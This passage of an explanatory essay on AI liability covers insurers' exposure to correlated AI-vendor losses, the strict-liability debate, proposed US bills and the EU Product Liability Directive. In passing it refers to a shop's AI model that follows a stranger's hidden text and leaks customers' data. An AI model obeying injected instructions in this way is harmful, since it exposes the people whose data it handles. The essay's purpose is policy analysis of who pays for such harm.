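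Insurers worry less about one very large claim than about many at once, which can happen when companies share a vendor. Suppose an insurer sells 700 policies at $10,000 a year each, collecting $7 million annually, and pays $500,000 per breach. With seven breaches in a typical year, it pays $3.5 million and makes a comfortable profit. If one vendor's failure causes a breach at all 700 customers, it owes $350 million, or 50 years of premiums. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once.

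An insurer that doesn't want to exclude AI altogether can, for example, limit what it pays for any single event, buy insurance of its own, or ask customers about their controls before selling a policy. Companies need to answer carefully. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a customer's policy, saying the customer had wrongly claimed to protect all its systems with a second login step. A shop that tells its insurer a person approves every refund, then switches on automatic approval, could have the same problem.

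### The dispute over strict liability

A victim suing for negligence has to prove that somebody was careless. Under strict liability, the responsible party pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), republished from The Conversation, argues that strict liability would move the risk from society to the companies that hope to earn vast revenues from AI.

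Victims' difficulty in getting evidence is a good reason for strict liability. Suppose a developer could spend $3 million on a safeguard that would prevent $5 million of harm to outsiders. If victims can prove carelessness only half the time, the developer expects to pay $2.5 million without the safeguard, so skipping it is cheaper. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay the full $5 million, so it has reason to buy the safeguard. This works only if victims can trace the harm to the developer's model, which they may not be able to do without its logs.

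Members of the US Congress have proposed changes in this direction. In October, Representative Lori Trahan put forward the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Sponsors of the broader SAFE AI Act announced an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later.

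*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill that would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would be strict liability if victims didn't have to prove carelessness. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. Hashim and colleagues call the liability rule ambitious and consider the delay the bill's biggest problem.

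Such a rule could change who pays for the shop's breach. Customers might be able to sue the model's developer, even though neither they nor the shop has a contract with it. But somebody would have to decide whether following a stranger's hidden text is an unintended action by the model or a foreseeable result of how the shop set up its assistant. The shop might still have to bear its own losses, since the draft is about harm to third parties.

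The main argument against strict liability for developers is that they don't control what their customers connect to the model. The same model does little harm in an assistant that only reads public documents, but can expose the data of 200,000 people in one with access to a database and email. If the developer always paid, the customer would have less reason to limit the assistant's access. A court could reduce this problem by making a careless customer pay a share, but it would then have to examine who was careless, an inquiry that strict liability is meant to avoid.

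Cost is another objection. A large developer could raise its prices to cover the losses, but a small one might go bankrupt after a single claim and leave the victims with nothing. A developer that lets anyone download its model has no records of how people use it and often earns nothing from those users. Compulsory insurance could protect victims, but insurers that already exclude AI from their policies may not want to offer this cover.

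American courts apply strict liability to activities such as blasting. The usual test requires that the activity is not in common use and that it poses a highly significant risk of physical harm even with reasonable care. AI office assistants are in common use, and most data leaks pose no such risk, so lawmakers would probably have to create a strict liability rule for breaches involving AI.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective product injures people, damages their property or destroys their personal files, they can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. A contract can't take that right away. Businesses can't use the directive to recover their own losses.

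A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in other cases, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies that build and use an AI system. One of those gaps would affect the shop's customers, because the product rules don't cover the leak of a name and address. They would have to claim under the GDPR instead, probably starting with the shop.
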